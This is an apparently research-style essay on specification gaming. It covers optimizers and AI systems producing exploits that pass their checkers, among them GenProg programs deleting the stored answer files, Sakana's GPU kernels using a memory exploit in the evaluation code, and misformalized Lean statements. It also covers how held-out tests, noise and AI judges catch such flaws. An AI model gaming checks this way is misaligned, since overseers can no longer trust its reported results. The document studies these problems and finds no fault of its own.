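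OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, raised a different difficulty because the official problem was itself open to dispute. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for showing whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Its official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution.

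| Alternative | Where the fluid is | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite space | With no outside force, every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | A repeating box | With no outside force, every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | Infinite space | Some smooth flow breaks down, perhaps under a smooth outside force |
| D | A repeating box | Some smooth flow breaks down, perhaps under a smooth outside force |

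In September 2026 OpenAI proved C and D using a smooth force that acts only in a limited region for a limited time. According to The Rundown AI, a fluid that starts at rest can develop unbounded speed in finite time while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

If A is false, some flow breaks down without a force, and C follows because the force in C may be zero. But A and C can also both be true, since the force may be what causes the breakdown. A proof of C that uses a nonzero force therefore does not show whether a flow can break down without one. Liu writes that mathematicians expected the forced version to be much easier and considers it less interesting.

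Whether OpenAI solved the intended problem depends on who defines it. Fefferman's description explicitly allows a force, so the result meets the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but it does not answer the question that Liu and others found most interesting. Unlike the flaw behind Dantzig's vinegar, this gap was visible to anyone who read the official description, and OpenAI itself said its result corresponded to statements C and D. The company said it did not intend to claim the prize money.

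A separate dispute was over whether the formal statement matched the informal one. OpenAI used the version already in *Formal Conjectures* and changed only technical details such as names and notation. This is good evidence that nobody had weakened the statement to make the proof easier, but it does not rule out a mistake in the collection's version, which had gone through the same review as the 291 statements that later needed repair.

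Liu reports that on 20 November 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof, produced with a great deal of help from AI, that a flow can break down without any force. When Liu wrote, they had not yet released the numerical part, and nobody had checked the proof independently.

### A correct statement and a faulty checker

A proof checker can also accept an invalid proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Lean accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker. The conjecture was stated correctly, but the proof was invalid, and a bug in Lean's kernel made it possible to prove anything. The developers'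 account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says that they had a fix within an hour of the report. The copy of nanoda was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advises anyone who might receive a malicious proof to keep both programs current. Less than a week earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had helped uncover another kernel bug, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Developers can fix a faulty checker once and recheck every old proof, and using several independent checkers means a false proof has to get past a different bug in each. Neither precaution helps with a misformalization, because even a bug-free checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

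## How the flaws were noticed, and surprises that were not flaws

An exploit passes its checker by definition, so the first warning has to come from somewhere else. In the cases so far, it came in one of four ways: a person read the solution and saw something wrong with it, the score was too good or too absurd to believe, the solution failed when researchers moved it to different hardware or built it, or a second check measured something the original checker had not and got a different result. The table lists ten cases in that order.

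| Flaw | First sign of trouble | What settled the diagnosis | Would the original checker have passed the solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar in Dantzig's diet | He read a menu that included 500 gallons of it | The false zero in his food table | Yes |
| Missing condition in Erdős 75 | Outside experts said Erdős had meant a different problem | Correct statements in other papers by Erdős | Yes |
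| Sims's twitching swimmers | Impossible speeds | An integration method that added energy to fast movements | Yes, but not with an accurate simulator |
| AlphaEvolve's irregular functions | Scores above a proven limit | The way the code estimated integrals | Yes, but not with exact integrals |
| Thompson's tone discriminator, which depended on its part of the chip | Lower fitness in another part | Never fully settled | Yes, in the original part |
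| Peptides designed with AlphaFold2 | 19 of 26 did not bind even moderately well in the laboratory | Not settled | Yes |
| Drela's first airfoil | High drag at lift values outside the score | The airflow over the bump | Yes |
| Layzell's radios | A weak, unsteady signal on an oscilloscope | Largely settled by the effect of a hand near the board | Yes |
| Sakana's GPU kernels | Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups | A memory exploit in the evaluation code | Yes, but not with sound evaluation code |
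| GenProg's patches | Most failed when researchers reran the tests | Reading the patches and the test scripts | Yes, but sound scripts would have rejected 304 of 414 |

The last column is "yes" in every row because a checker accepted all of these solutions. A better version of the same checker would have helped in some cases but not in others. For example, computing the integrals exactly would have exposed AlphaEvolve's functions, but the vinegar would have passed even with perfect arithmetic.

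Some flaws could have been noticed in more than one way. Dantzig measured fullness by dry weight, and 500 gallons of vinegar weigh about two tons. If he had looked at the total score before the menu, it would have alarmed him.

### What each kind of warning requires

Reading a solution reveals a flaw only if the reader knows something that the specification leaves out. Sometimes almost anyone knows enough. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a lens system that met every formal requirement and outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Other cases need a specialist. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the arrangement of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The layouts scored very well on a standard geological measure, and the experimenters were delighted until an expert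 said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could accept them, because they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

People can recognize that a score is too good only if they have some idea of what a good score should be. For AlphaEvolve's functions, a theorem set the limit. Robert Feldt, who evolved the aircraft brake that exploited a number overflow, had only his sense that the problem was hard. His search produced nearly perfect brakes almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and then checked the simulator. Layzell was hoping for a good score, so his radios' scores did not look suspicious.

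Building a solution, or moving it somewhere new, can expose a flaw even when nobody knows what score to expect and no expert has examined the solution. But it can be expensive and often reveals little about the cause, as with the peptides that did not bind. A second check can cost much less. For his, Drela used the same flow program that had guided his search and changed only the lift.

### From a warning to a diagnosis

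A warning is reason enough to reject a solution, but to repair the specification, people also need to know which condition is missing, and the rejected solution may not show them.

In one GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers read these programs and found that they were still broken. Another candidate program had deleted the stored files when it ran, and with the files gone, the test code gave every program a perfect score. Most of the programs with perfect scores had done nothing unusual, so reading them could not reveal the cause.

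A diagnosis can also be too narrow. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some creatures improved almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole that kicked its foot off the ground and toppled, so the foot swung upwards as the head fell. The new score no longer rewarded standing tall, but it still rewarded being tall and falling over. Measuring the height of the body's lowest point at each moment would have left little to gain from either trick.

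One way to test whether a suspected flaw has been correctly identified is to fix it and run the search again. Charles Ofria did this with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to study how they cope with harmful mutations without letting them evolve to copy faster. Whenever an organism mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise.

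Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. He replaced them with random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose because the organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

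### What the known cases can show

We know about these flaws because someone noticed them and told others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* calls its anecdotes "greatest hits" and gives three reasons why such episodes rarely reach journals. Researchers consider surprise too subjective for a scientific paper, the surprises were usually unrelated to the research question or got in its way, and papers conventionally present the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. Usually, the paper says, "bugs are fixed, experiments are refocused", and the story survives only in conversation.

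The known cases leave out flaws that nobody has noticed, as well as flaws that a routine test caught within minutes and nobody thought worth mentioning. They also over-represent good stories. People are more likely to retell a story about a creature that swims at an impossible speed than one about a design that performs 5 percent worse than promised.

The effect can be large. If absurd and subtle flaws were equally common, but people noticed 90 percent of the absurd ones and only 5 percent of the subtle ones, about 95 percent of the known flaws would be absurd. The ten cases in the table therefore show that each kind of warning can work, but not what share of flaws it catches.

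Some studies in earlier sections partly avoid this problem because researchers examined every solution in a defined set, such as GenProg's 414 patches or the 200 answers from Aletheia that mathematicians could grade. The researchers could therefore measure how often flaws occurred, but only flaws that the examiners could see.

Comparing two independent inspections can give a rough estimate of how many exploits remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 10 exploits in a set of designs, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's exploits. If it found the same share of all exploits, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. The estimate will be too low if some exploits are hard for everyone to see, for example because both teams take the same condition for granted.

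### Surprises that turned out to be right

Treating every surprising result as an exploit would throw away good solutions. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a multiplexer, a device that uses some of its inputs to select which of the others to pass on. The system returned a set of rules that seemed too small to do the job. Hodjat's team expected to find a bug in the scoring, but when they tested the rules on every possible case, all the answers were correct.

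The exhaustive test had shown that the solution was right. The team then read the code and found that the rules relied on the order in which the software evaluated them, so they could give different answers in software that used another order.

A sound solution can also expose a fault in the simulator. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, and one set of experiments took five times as long as usual. When they watched the arm, they found that a change to the simulator had disabled its main motor, making the task harder than they intended. The networks had solved it anyway by swinging the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, which turned the arm.

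### A robot that walked without its feet

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. They prepared many gaits in simulation so that a damaged robot could try several and keep one that worked.

To make the gaits varied, the team recorded the share of time that each leg touched the ground and rounded it to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Six legs with five possible values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The search tried 40 million gaits and kept the fastest one for each combination, filling about 13,000 of them. The team assumed that the combination with 0 percent for all six legs would stay empty. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

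The score alone was not enough to distinguish this gait from several known exploits. Cheney's soft robots had moved by sinking into the ground, and Sims's first land creatures had grown tall and gained speed by falling over. The video showed a robot taking repeated steps with its feet in the air, which made both explanations unlikely. The gait suited the purpose of the repertoire, because a robot with damaged feet might need to walk without them. The specification therefore covered a useful gait that the team had wrongly thought impossible.

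The video came from the simulator, however, so it could not show that the gait would work on a real robot. Cully and colleagues allowed for this by treating every simulated speed as provisional. After each physical trial, the program corrected the speed it expected from similar gaits. For a single trial, the rule is approximately

new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

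where similarity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a gait should reach 0.40 metres per second but manages only 0.10. The program then lowers its prediction for a gait with a similarity of 0.5 by 0.15. A gait that depended on a simulator error would lose its advantage once the robot tried it, and so would similar gaits, even if nobody identified the error.

The repertoire worked well on the real robot. Undamaged, it reached a median of 0.32 metres per second, compared with 0.24 for a standard hand-designed gait. With one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, or with two legs missing, the robot reached 0.17 to 0.24, while the standard gait fell to 0.05 or less.

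Measuring the elbow gait's speed would have required a different method, because the robot estimated its progress with a camera mounted on its top, which would be underneath if it walked on its back. When damage made the robot flip over, the camera software sometimes reported that it had moved several metres, so Cully and colleagues counted any reading below zero or above 2 metres as zero. The fastest simulated gaits covered about 2 metres in the five-second trial, so the limit excluded impossible readings, but a false reading of 1 metre would have passed. An outside camera or a tape measure would have avoided the problem.

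### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO observatory detects them by comparing laser light from two 4-kilometre arms. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) used a program to search for better detector layouts. The program started from a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable settings. It could change the layout by changing these settings, because making a mirror almost fully transparent effectively removes it.

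After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the search found 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, even when the researchers retuned Voyager for the same signals. For signals from the aftermath of a neutron-star merger, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive, so it could detect such events 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space almost 70 times as large. Adhikari told Wired that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the Detection of Gravity Waves*, 2025).

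Some early results were exploits. The program scored each design by its simulated sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When Krenn and colleagues used fewer, the search produced designs with very narrow sensitivity peaks exactly at the tested frequencies, much as Drela's optimizer had put one bump on the wing for each tested value of lift. The main comparison with Voyager also left out thermal noise, the random jiggling of the mirror coatings. The researchers later found that this noise was unacceptably high in designs with very short cavities between mirrors. They raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimized those designs again.

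To find where the remaining gains came from, they simplified the designs. A program set each mirror or beam splitter to its highest or lowest transparency and kept the change if sensitivity hardly fell. Thompson had found the important cells in his circuit in a similar way, by holding others constant. The researchers then simplified three designs further by hand. For the merger design, they gave up half the sensitivity to get a layout they could explain.

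The researchers could then test explanations one at a time. In the design for detecting supernovae, they suspected that the pressure of laser light on two 10-gram mirrors was amplifying the signal. To test this, they set all the mirror masses to infinity in the simulation, so that light could not move the mirrors. The comparison showed that light pressure had made the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding only a little quantum noise. The gain therefore came from a known effect called an optical spring, which physicists had already proposed for LIGO's existing layout, and not from a gap between tested frequencies.

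This explanation makes the design more credible, but it cannot rule out problems that the simulator omits. Thermal noise had been one such problem. Krenn and colleagues, whose evidence comes from simulation, say that mirror control and light losses also need detailed study. Kuthunur reports in *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* that a few of the designs could become upgrades to existing observatories if they test successfully.

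### Correct answers marked wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 50 unpublished physics research calculations, which experts contributed along with their own answers. The researchers converted the answers to numbers so that they could grade the systems without judging whether two formulas were equivalent. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every one of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

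These answers were the reverse of exploits, because they solved the intended problem but failed the check. A mismatch showed that at least one of the two, the answer or the check, was wrong, but not which. Other mismatches came from the AI's errors. For example, on a problem about black holes in four dimensions, two weaker models used published formulas that hold only in five dimensions. To tell the two kinds of mismatch apart, someone had to understand the calculation well enough to find the faulty step.

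The better the AI system, the more likely it is that a mismatch comes from an error in the answer key. Suppose that 6 percent of the experts' original answers were wrong, and that the experts and the AI made errors independently and never gave the same wrong answer. Astra, which gave 1 wrong answer in 50, would then be right in about three quarters of its mismatches. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which missed 23 of the 50, would be right in about 7 percent. Checking the key at every mismatch is therefore worthwhile for a strong model, but would mostly waste the experts' time for a weak one.

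The written problems had flaws too. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two that did not fully specify their conventions, so Chandra and colleagues accepted answers based on any convention the models had used. The only problem Astra missed, which no other model solved either, asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. Its intended solution relied on a loose reading of the wording, but the researchers kept the problem because physicists often have to work from imprecise data. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded other leading physics benchmarks also found broken evaluations.

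The errors in the experts' solutions came to light because Astra's answers differed from theirs, which prompted a review. If Astra and an expert had both relied on the same faulty formula, their answers would have matched and no review would have followed. Some experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A correct number can also come from a faulty derivation, and *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that numerical agreement alone does not establish that an analytical argument is valid.

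## Tests that catch flaws without anyone understanding the solution

People can deliberately provoke disagreements like the one between GPT-6 Astra and the physicists by checking a finished design, or the specification itself, with tests the search did not use. A computer can run most of these tests, and nobody has to know how the design works.

### Held-out conditions and second models

A *held-out condition* is a condition that the search never used, kept for testing the finished solution. Drela used held-out lift values to expose flaws in his first airfoil. This took little work because he had to test only the finished airfoil, not every candidate.

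For a computer program, the held-out conditions are new inputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses an AI system to look for valid inputs on which candidate programs give different answers. One task was to remove neighbouring pairs of numbers from a list to maximise the sum of their differences. One candidate passed all the benchmark's tests, but a newly generated input showed that it was wrong. The method can't detect a mistake that all the candidates share, because it relies on differences between their answers.

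The time step of a simulation can serve as a held-out condition, and changing it requires no knowledge of the design. In the earlier example of Euler's method, a weight oscillating on a spring five times a second ended ten seconds with about 19,000 times its original energy. Halving the time step reduces this to about 140 times. A real spring's energy does not depend on the time step, so a change this large exposes the error. This check doubles the computing time for each design tested.

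Other errors, such as those from fitting a model to faulty data, stay the same whatever the conditions. People can find these by scoring the design with a second, independently built model. This is often expensive, and it works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. The related models AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold-Multimer, for example, both favoured eight peptides that did not bind even moderately well.

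### Noise that hides a simulator's errors

Adding random noise to a simulator can keep a search from fitting its designs to the simulator's small errors. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested this on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. They measured how the real robot's sensors and wheels responded, fitted equations to the results, and recorded how much the readings varied.

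They then evolved neural networks to control the simulated robot in two tasks, covering ground without hitting obstacles and driving towards a lamp. For each task they ran the search five times without noise, five times with the noise level they had measured, and five times with twice that level. Each of the 30 runs made 1,000 evaluations, and each evaluation consisted of two 20-second trials. They loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and marked each network out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

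| Noise in the simulator | Match with reality, obstacles | Match with reality, lamp | Behaviour in simulation, obstacles | Behaviour in simulation, lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

One network that evolved in a simulator without noise circled the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. It did not respond to anything on one side of the robot, which did no harm in simulation because the same situation always produced the same turn. The real robot's turns varied, so it drifted off its route and hit things. For example, if each turn is off by a random 2 degrees or so, the heading is typically off by 10 degrees after 25 turns. With realistic noise in the simulator, the network would have drifted during the search and scored badly.

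Too much noise in the simulator created a different exploit. One of the lamp-seeking networks used two sensors, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were barely lit, and their signals were too weak to turn both wheels forward at once. In simulation, the doubled noise kept pushing the signals over the threshold, so the robot advanced. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The network scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for how well that behaviour matched the real robot's.

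The evidence is modest, because Jakobi and colleagues gave the marks themselves and each average covers only five runs. Individual marks for the match with reality ranged from 6 to 10 with the measured noise and from 4 to 8 with no noise. But the two failures have clear explanations, which show why the amount of noise matters.

Adding noise takes little computing time, but somebody has to measure the real device to know how much to add. The Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than most robots. Noise also does little against large, consistent errors. Sims's swimmers gained energy from every fast twitch, so small random variations in their strokes would have removed very little of it.

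### Optimizing over a range of conditions

Drela's own fix was to score each airfoil at several lift values. This slows the search, and the designer must decide how much weight to give each value.

Drela had proposed that the number of conditions should grow with the number of design parameters. Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, proved that it must exceed the number of parameters. Suppose a design has m free parameters, the score is a weighted sum of the drag at r conditions, and drag varies smoothly. The *gradient* at a condition lists how quickly the drag there changes with each parameter.

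1. At the optimum, no small change in the parameters reduces the score in proportion to the size of the change. The weighted gradients therefore add up to zero.
2. Each gradient is then a combination of the others, so together they cover at most r − 1 independent directions.
3. If r is no larger than m, there is some way of changing the design that lies outside all those directions. A small change of this kind, of size t, alters the drag at the tested conditions only by amounts proportional to t².
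4. At an untested condition where the drag does respond to this change, a step one way or the other lowers it by an amount proportional to t. For small t, this is far more than the loss at the tested conditions.

A design with one parameter, x, shows the trade-off. Suppose the drag at condition c is 1 + (x − c)². Optimizing for c = 0 gives x = 0. Moving x to 0.01 would add only 0.0001 to the drag at c = 0 and reduce it by 0.0199 at c = 1, but the optimizer doesn't make this change because the score doesn't include c = 1.

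Drela's airfoil with six bumps had 90 free parameters, so by this theorem it needed at least 91 conditions. Even 91 might not be enough, since they could all lie close together. Scoring each airfoil by its worst tested condition does not avoid the problem either. Li, Huyse and Padula proved that, with suitable weights and some technical assumptions, this gives the same solutions as the weighted sum. They instead choose each step of the search so that drag falls across the whole range of speeds, which lets a designer stop early to save computing time without getting random distortions in the shape.

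### Testing a specification with known answers

People can also test a specification before any search begins by checking it on questions they can already answer. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 such test statements, along with 608 basic facts about its definitions. It includes proofs of 98 percent of each, and Lean can find many such proofs automatically.

A test statement could have caught an error in one of the definitions that the project had to repair. A group has *polynomial growth* if the number of elements within n steps of a starting point never exceeds C × nᵈ, for some constants C and d. On an endless square grid, there is 1 point within 0 steps, 5 within one step and 13 within two, or 2n² + 2n + 1 in general, so the grid has polynomial growth in the ordinary sense. But the Lean definition also applied the bound at n = 0, where C × nᵈ is zero for any positive d, while the grid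 already has one point. Setting d to zero does not help, because the bound is then constant and the grid outgrows it. A contributor who tried to prove that the grid has polynomial growth would have failed, and could have found the error without knowing how to solve the open problem.

Test statements and other supporting facts make up 81 percent of the entries based on the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, but only 19 percent of those based on Erdős problems. Sequences are easy to test because the encyclopedia lists their first values. Testing a definition cannot reveal a condition missing from the conjecture that uses it. Erdős 728, for example, lacked an upper limit, although factorials and logarithms were correctly defined.

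Code that scores software should be tested on both correct and incorrect programs. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of a test suite for AI-written programs, which included running a reference program through the tests. The audit found 28 defects, of which 24 had caused the suite to reject correct work and two had caused it to accept incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the AI model for all but one of the discrepancies. A correct reference program is good at exposing wrongful rejections, but it cannot show whether the tests would accept an exploit.

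*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) generates wrong answers automatically. A faulty math checker accepted 83 percent of them because it looked for the right number anywhere before the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none, but it was tested only on the kinds of wrong answer the generator produced.

Another way to test a formal statement is to try to prove and disprove it, as AlphaProof does. *FaithformBench* (2026) sorts the outcomes into proved, refuted and inconclusive. If the original claim is known to be true, a refutation shows that the formal version is wrong. In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had language models compare each benchmark statement with its source, then used attempted disproofs as the last automatic filter. The disproofs removed only 1.6 percent of the statements. Twelve experts then spent 22 days reading the rest, at $6.89 per statement, and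 rejected 28 percent.

*Ground False* reports an audit of 367 statements from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics in Lean, in which 204 did not match their sources. Of these, 104 were false, so even a perfect prover could have refuted only about half of the mismatched statements.

Nobody knows in advance how an open problem will be resolved. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved conjectures about sequences, accepts a proof of either a conjecture or its negation. According to the paper, some conjectures are probably misformalized, so an AI model could earn credit for disproving an incorrect formal statement rather than the original conjecture.

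### Comparing a specification with its source

A language model can judge whether a formal statement means the same as the original. This is much cheaper than employing experts and can catch errors that leave the statement true. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on 200 formal statements and definitions from graduate textbooks. The best, GPT-5.2, correctly judged 86 percent of the definitions and 80 percent of the other statements. CriticLean, a model trained for this task, scored 86 percent on an easier benchmark but only 75 percent on the graduate-level statements.

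Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, accepted a translation only if Lean could process it and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. This rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections. Adding Gemini as a second judge changed few verdicts, since across all the systems tested it accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted.

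False alarms become a larger share of the rejections as translations improve, for the same reason as with the physics answer key. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, other AI models reviewed its 54 rejections and found real translation errors in only 4.

Mei and Douglas (2026) combined several kinds of test in *Beyond LLM Judge*. GPT-5.5 compared each Lean statement directly with the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro also translated the Lean back into English without seeing any comments, and GPT-5.5 compared the translation with the original. Where possible, a program calculated both sides of a formula at sample points, and another looked for vacuous statements. A statement had to pass every test that applied to it.

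| Set of statements | Wrong statements accepted, GPT-5.5 alone | Wrong statements accepted, combined tests | Correct statements flagged, GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged, combined tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 28 of 289 | 5 of 289 | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Beyond Compilation | 10 of 106 | 3 of 106 | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | 26 of 204 | 14 of 204 | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combined tests missed 2 to 7 percent of the wrong statements, compared with 9 to 13 percent for GPT-5.5 alone. Among the statements that passed, the share of wrong ones fell from 15.7 to 4.8 percent for special functions, from 4.4 to 1.9 percent for Beyond Compilation and from 14.8 to 9.2 percent for ProofNet. However, the combined tests also left many more correct statements for experts or other AI systems to review. These figures depend on the labels in each set, some of which were wrong.

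Every AI judge in the comparison accepted two flawed statements that the other tests caught. One was vacuous, because it assumed an ordering of infinitely many numbers that cannot exist. The other was a faithful translation of a false claim. It concerned any function f that is smooth (in the sense of complex analysis) on and around the unit disk, with f(0) not zero. The claim was that a single constant C satisfies

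|1 − Tₘ(z)| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every whole number m from 0 upwards and every z in the disk, where Tₘ(z) is the power series of f(z) ÷ f(0) up to the term in zᵐ. The numerical test tried f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1. Then T₁(z) = 1 + z, so the left side is |z| and C would have to be at least 1/|z|. As z approaches zero, this exceeds any constant.

A judge that compares two texts can correctly report that they match even when both are wrong. The numerical test does not depend on the original wording, so it can find errors in the source. In the Beyond Compilation set, it flagged 41 statements that had been labeled correct, and experts found defects in all of them. But it cannot handle many limits and infinite sums, and it can miss errors confined to a few isolated points between its samples, as with AlphaEvolve's functions.

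### Each test is another specification

All these tests have written conditions and a written rule for passing. Adding a test means that a solution must meet the original specification and also pass the test. This rules out exploits that fail the test, along with any good solutions that fail it, but an exploit that satisfies both is still accepted. If the same people wrote the specification and the test, they may well have left the same condition out of both.

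For each of five flaws from earlier sections, the table lists one test that would probably have exposed it and one that would probably have missed it.

| Flaw | Would probably expose it | Would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Shorter time steps | Small random variations in each stroke |
| Drela's first airfoil | Other lift values | A second flow program at the same lift |
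| Layzell's radios | A shielded room | Ten more boards on the same bench |
| 200 bouillon cubes a day | A limit on salt | A more accurate food table |
| Missing condition in Erdős 75 | Comparison with his 1982 paper | Comparison with the 1995 paper that the website copied |

Mechanical tests are good at finding numerical errors and fragile designs, because people can set them up without suspecting a particular flaw. Anyone with a simulator can shorten its time steps, add noise or vary the operating conditions. These tests are poor at finding a condition that nobody thought of. Someone would think to test in a shielded room only if they suspected stray radio signals, or to limit salt only if they knew that a person might eat too much of it.

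### When the search can try again

An audit that works well on one finished design can fail if the search keeps submitting designs until something passes. Suppose the audit misses 5 percent of exploits, about as many as Mei and Douglas's combined tests missed. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of N exploits gets through is

1 − 0.95ᴺ.

If an audit has a 5 percent chance of missing each exploit, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is 51 percent for 14 exploits, 90 percent for 45 and 99.4 percent for 100. To keep that chance below 5 percent for 100 exploits, the audit could miss no more than about one exploit in 2,000.

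If a second audit had the same miss rate and made independent mistakes, the risk that at least one of 100 exploits would get past both audits would fall to 22 percent. But if the second audit missed 60 percent of the exploits that the first one missed, the risk would still be 95 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that different language models make correlated errors, so adding another AI judge may help less than it appears to.

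The harm from allowing repeated submissions depends on how often the search can find a genuine solution. Imagine 200 projects, where half quickly produce a genuine solution and the other half produce only exploits. Suppose the audit passes every genuine solution and 5% of exploits. If each project may submit one design, about 105 designs pass, and 5 of them are exploits. If each may submit up to 100, about 199 pass, and half of them are exploits. Stroebl and colleagues saw a similar pattern in AI-written code.

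Real submissions are rarely independent. If all 100 exploits use the same trick, an audit that detects it will reject every one. A search that uses feedback from each rejection may need far fewer than 100 attempts to get an exploit past the audit, especially if the audit returns a score instead of a pass or fail.

A held-out condition no longer works as an independent test once it becomes part of the search. Drela found this when he added lift coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5 to his score and the optimized airfoil developed a bump for each.

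Designers can overfit to a held-out condition even if they never give it to the optimizer. Each time they see a poor result and revise the specification to improve it, they fit the next design partly to that test. This happens more slowly than in a computer search, but after many revisions a good result is weaker evidence than it was at first. Designers who want an independent final test therefore have to keep some conditions unused until they stop making changes.

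## Whether checking without understanding is enough

A solution can pass held-out tests and checks by a second model and AI judges, and still fail under a condition that nobody thought to test. One response is to require that somebody understand a solution before anyone relies on it. The argument for this requirement has three premises.

1. A checker tests a solution only against the written specification.
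2. People leave conditions out of specifications because they never thought of them.
3. Such omissions often come to light only when someone sees how a solution works.

If all three are true, people who check solutions and never try to understand them will accept some exploits.

### How far the cases support the premises

The first premise is true by definition, and extra tests do not get around it, since each one only adds another written condition.

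Cases from every field covered so far support the second. Dantzig's doctor saw no need for a limit on salt, and Erdős dropped a condition from a problem that he stated correctly elsewhere. These cases show that competent people leave things out, but not how often. The closest figure to a rate comes from Aletheia, where only 13 of 63 correct answers addressed the problem Erdős had intended. Most of the other 50 depended on the meaning of a term rather than a missing condition.

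The third premise is too strong. In all ten cases in the earlier table, people could notice the first sign of trouble without knowing how the solution worked. Dantzig rejected the vinegar before he knew why it was on the menu, and Sims could see that his swimmers were too fast without knowing where their energy came from. Understanding mattered mainly afterwards, when people had to repair the specification.

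Thorough testing missed a few flaws that people found only by reading the solution. Hodjat's multiplexer rules passed an exhaustive test, and only reading the code showed that they might fail in other software. Qi and colleagues read the GenProg patches that had passed every test and found that nearly all of them were wrong.

These cases support the weaker premise that some omissions escape every test people apply until someone sees how a solution works. That premise is enough for the conclusion if the search finds a solution that exploits one of these omissions. Nobody knows how common they are, because flaws that escape both tests and readers go unrecorded, so "some exploits" could mean one solution in a hundred or one in a million.

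### The moon and the missiles

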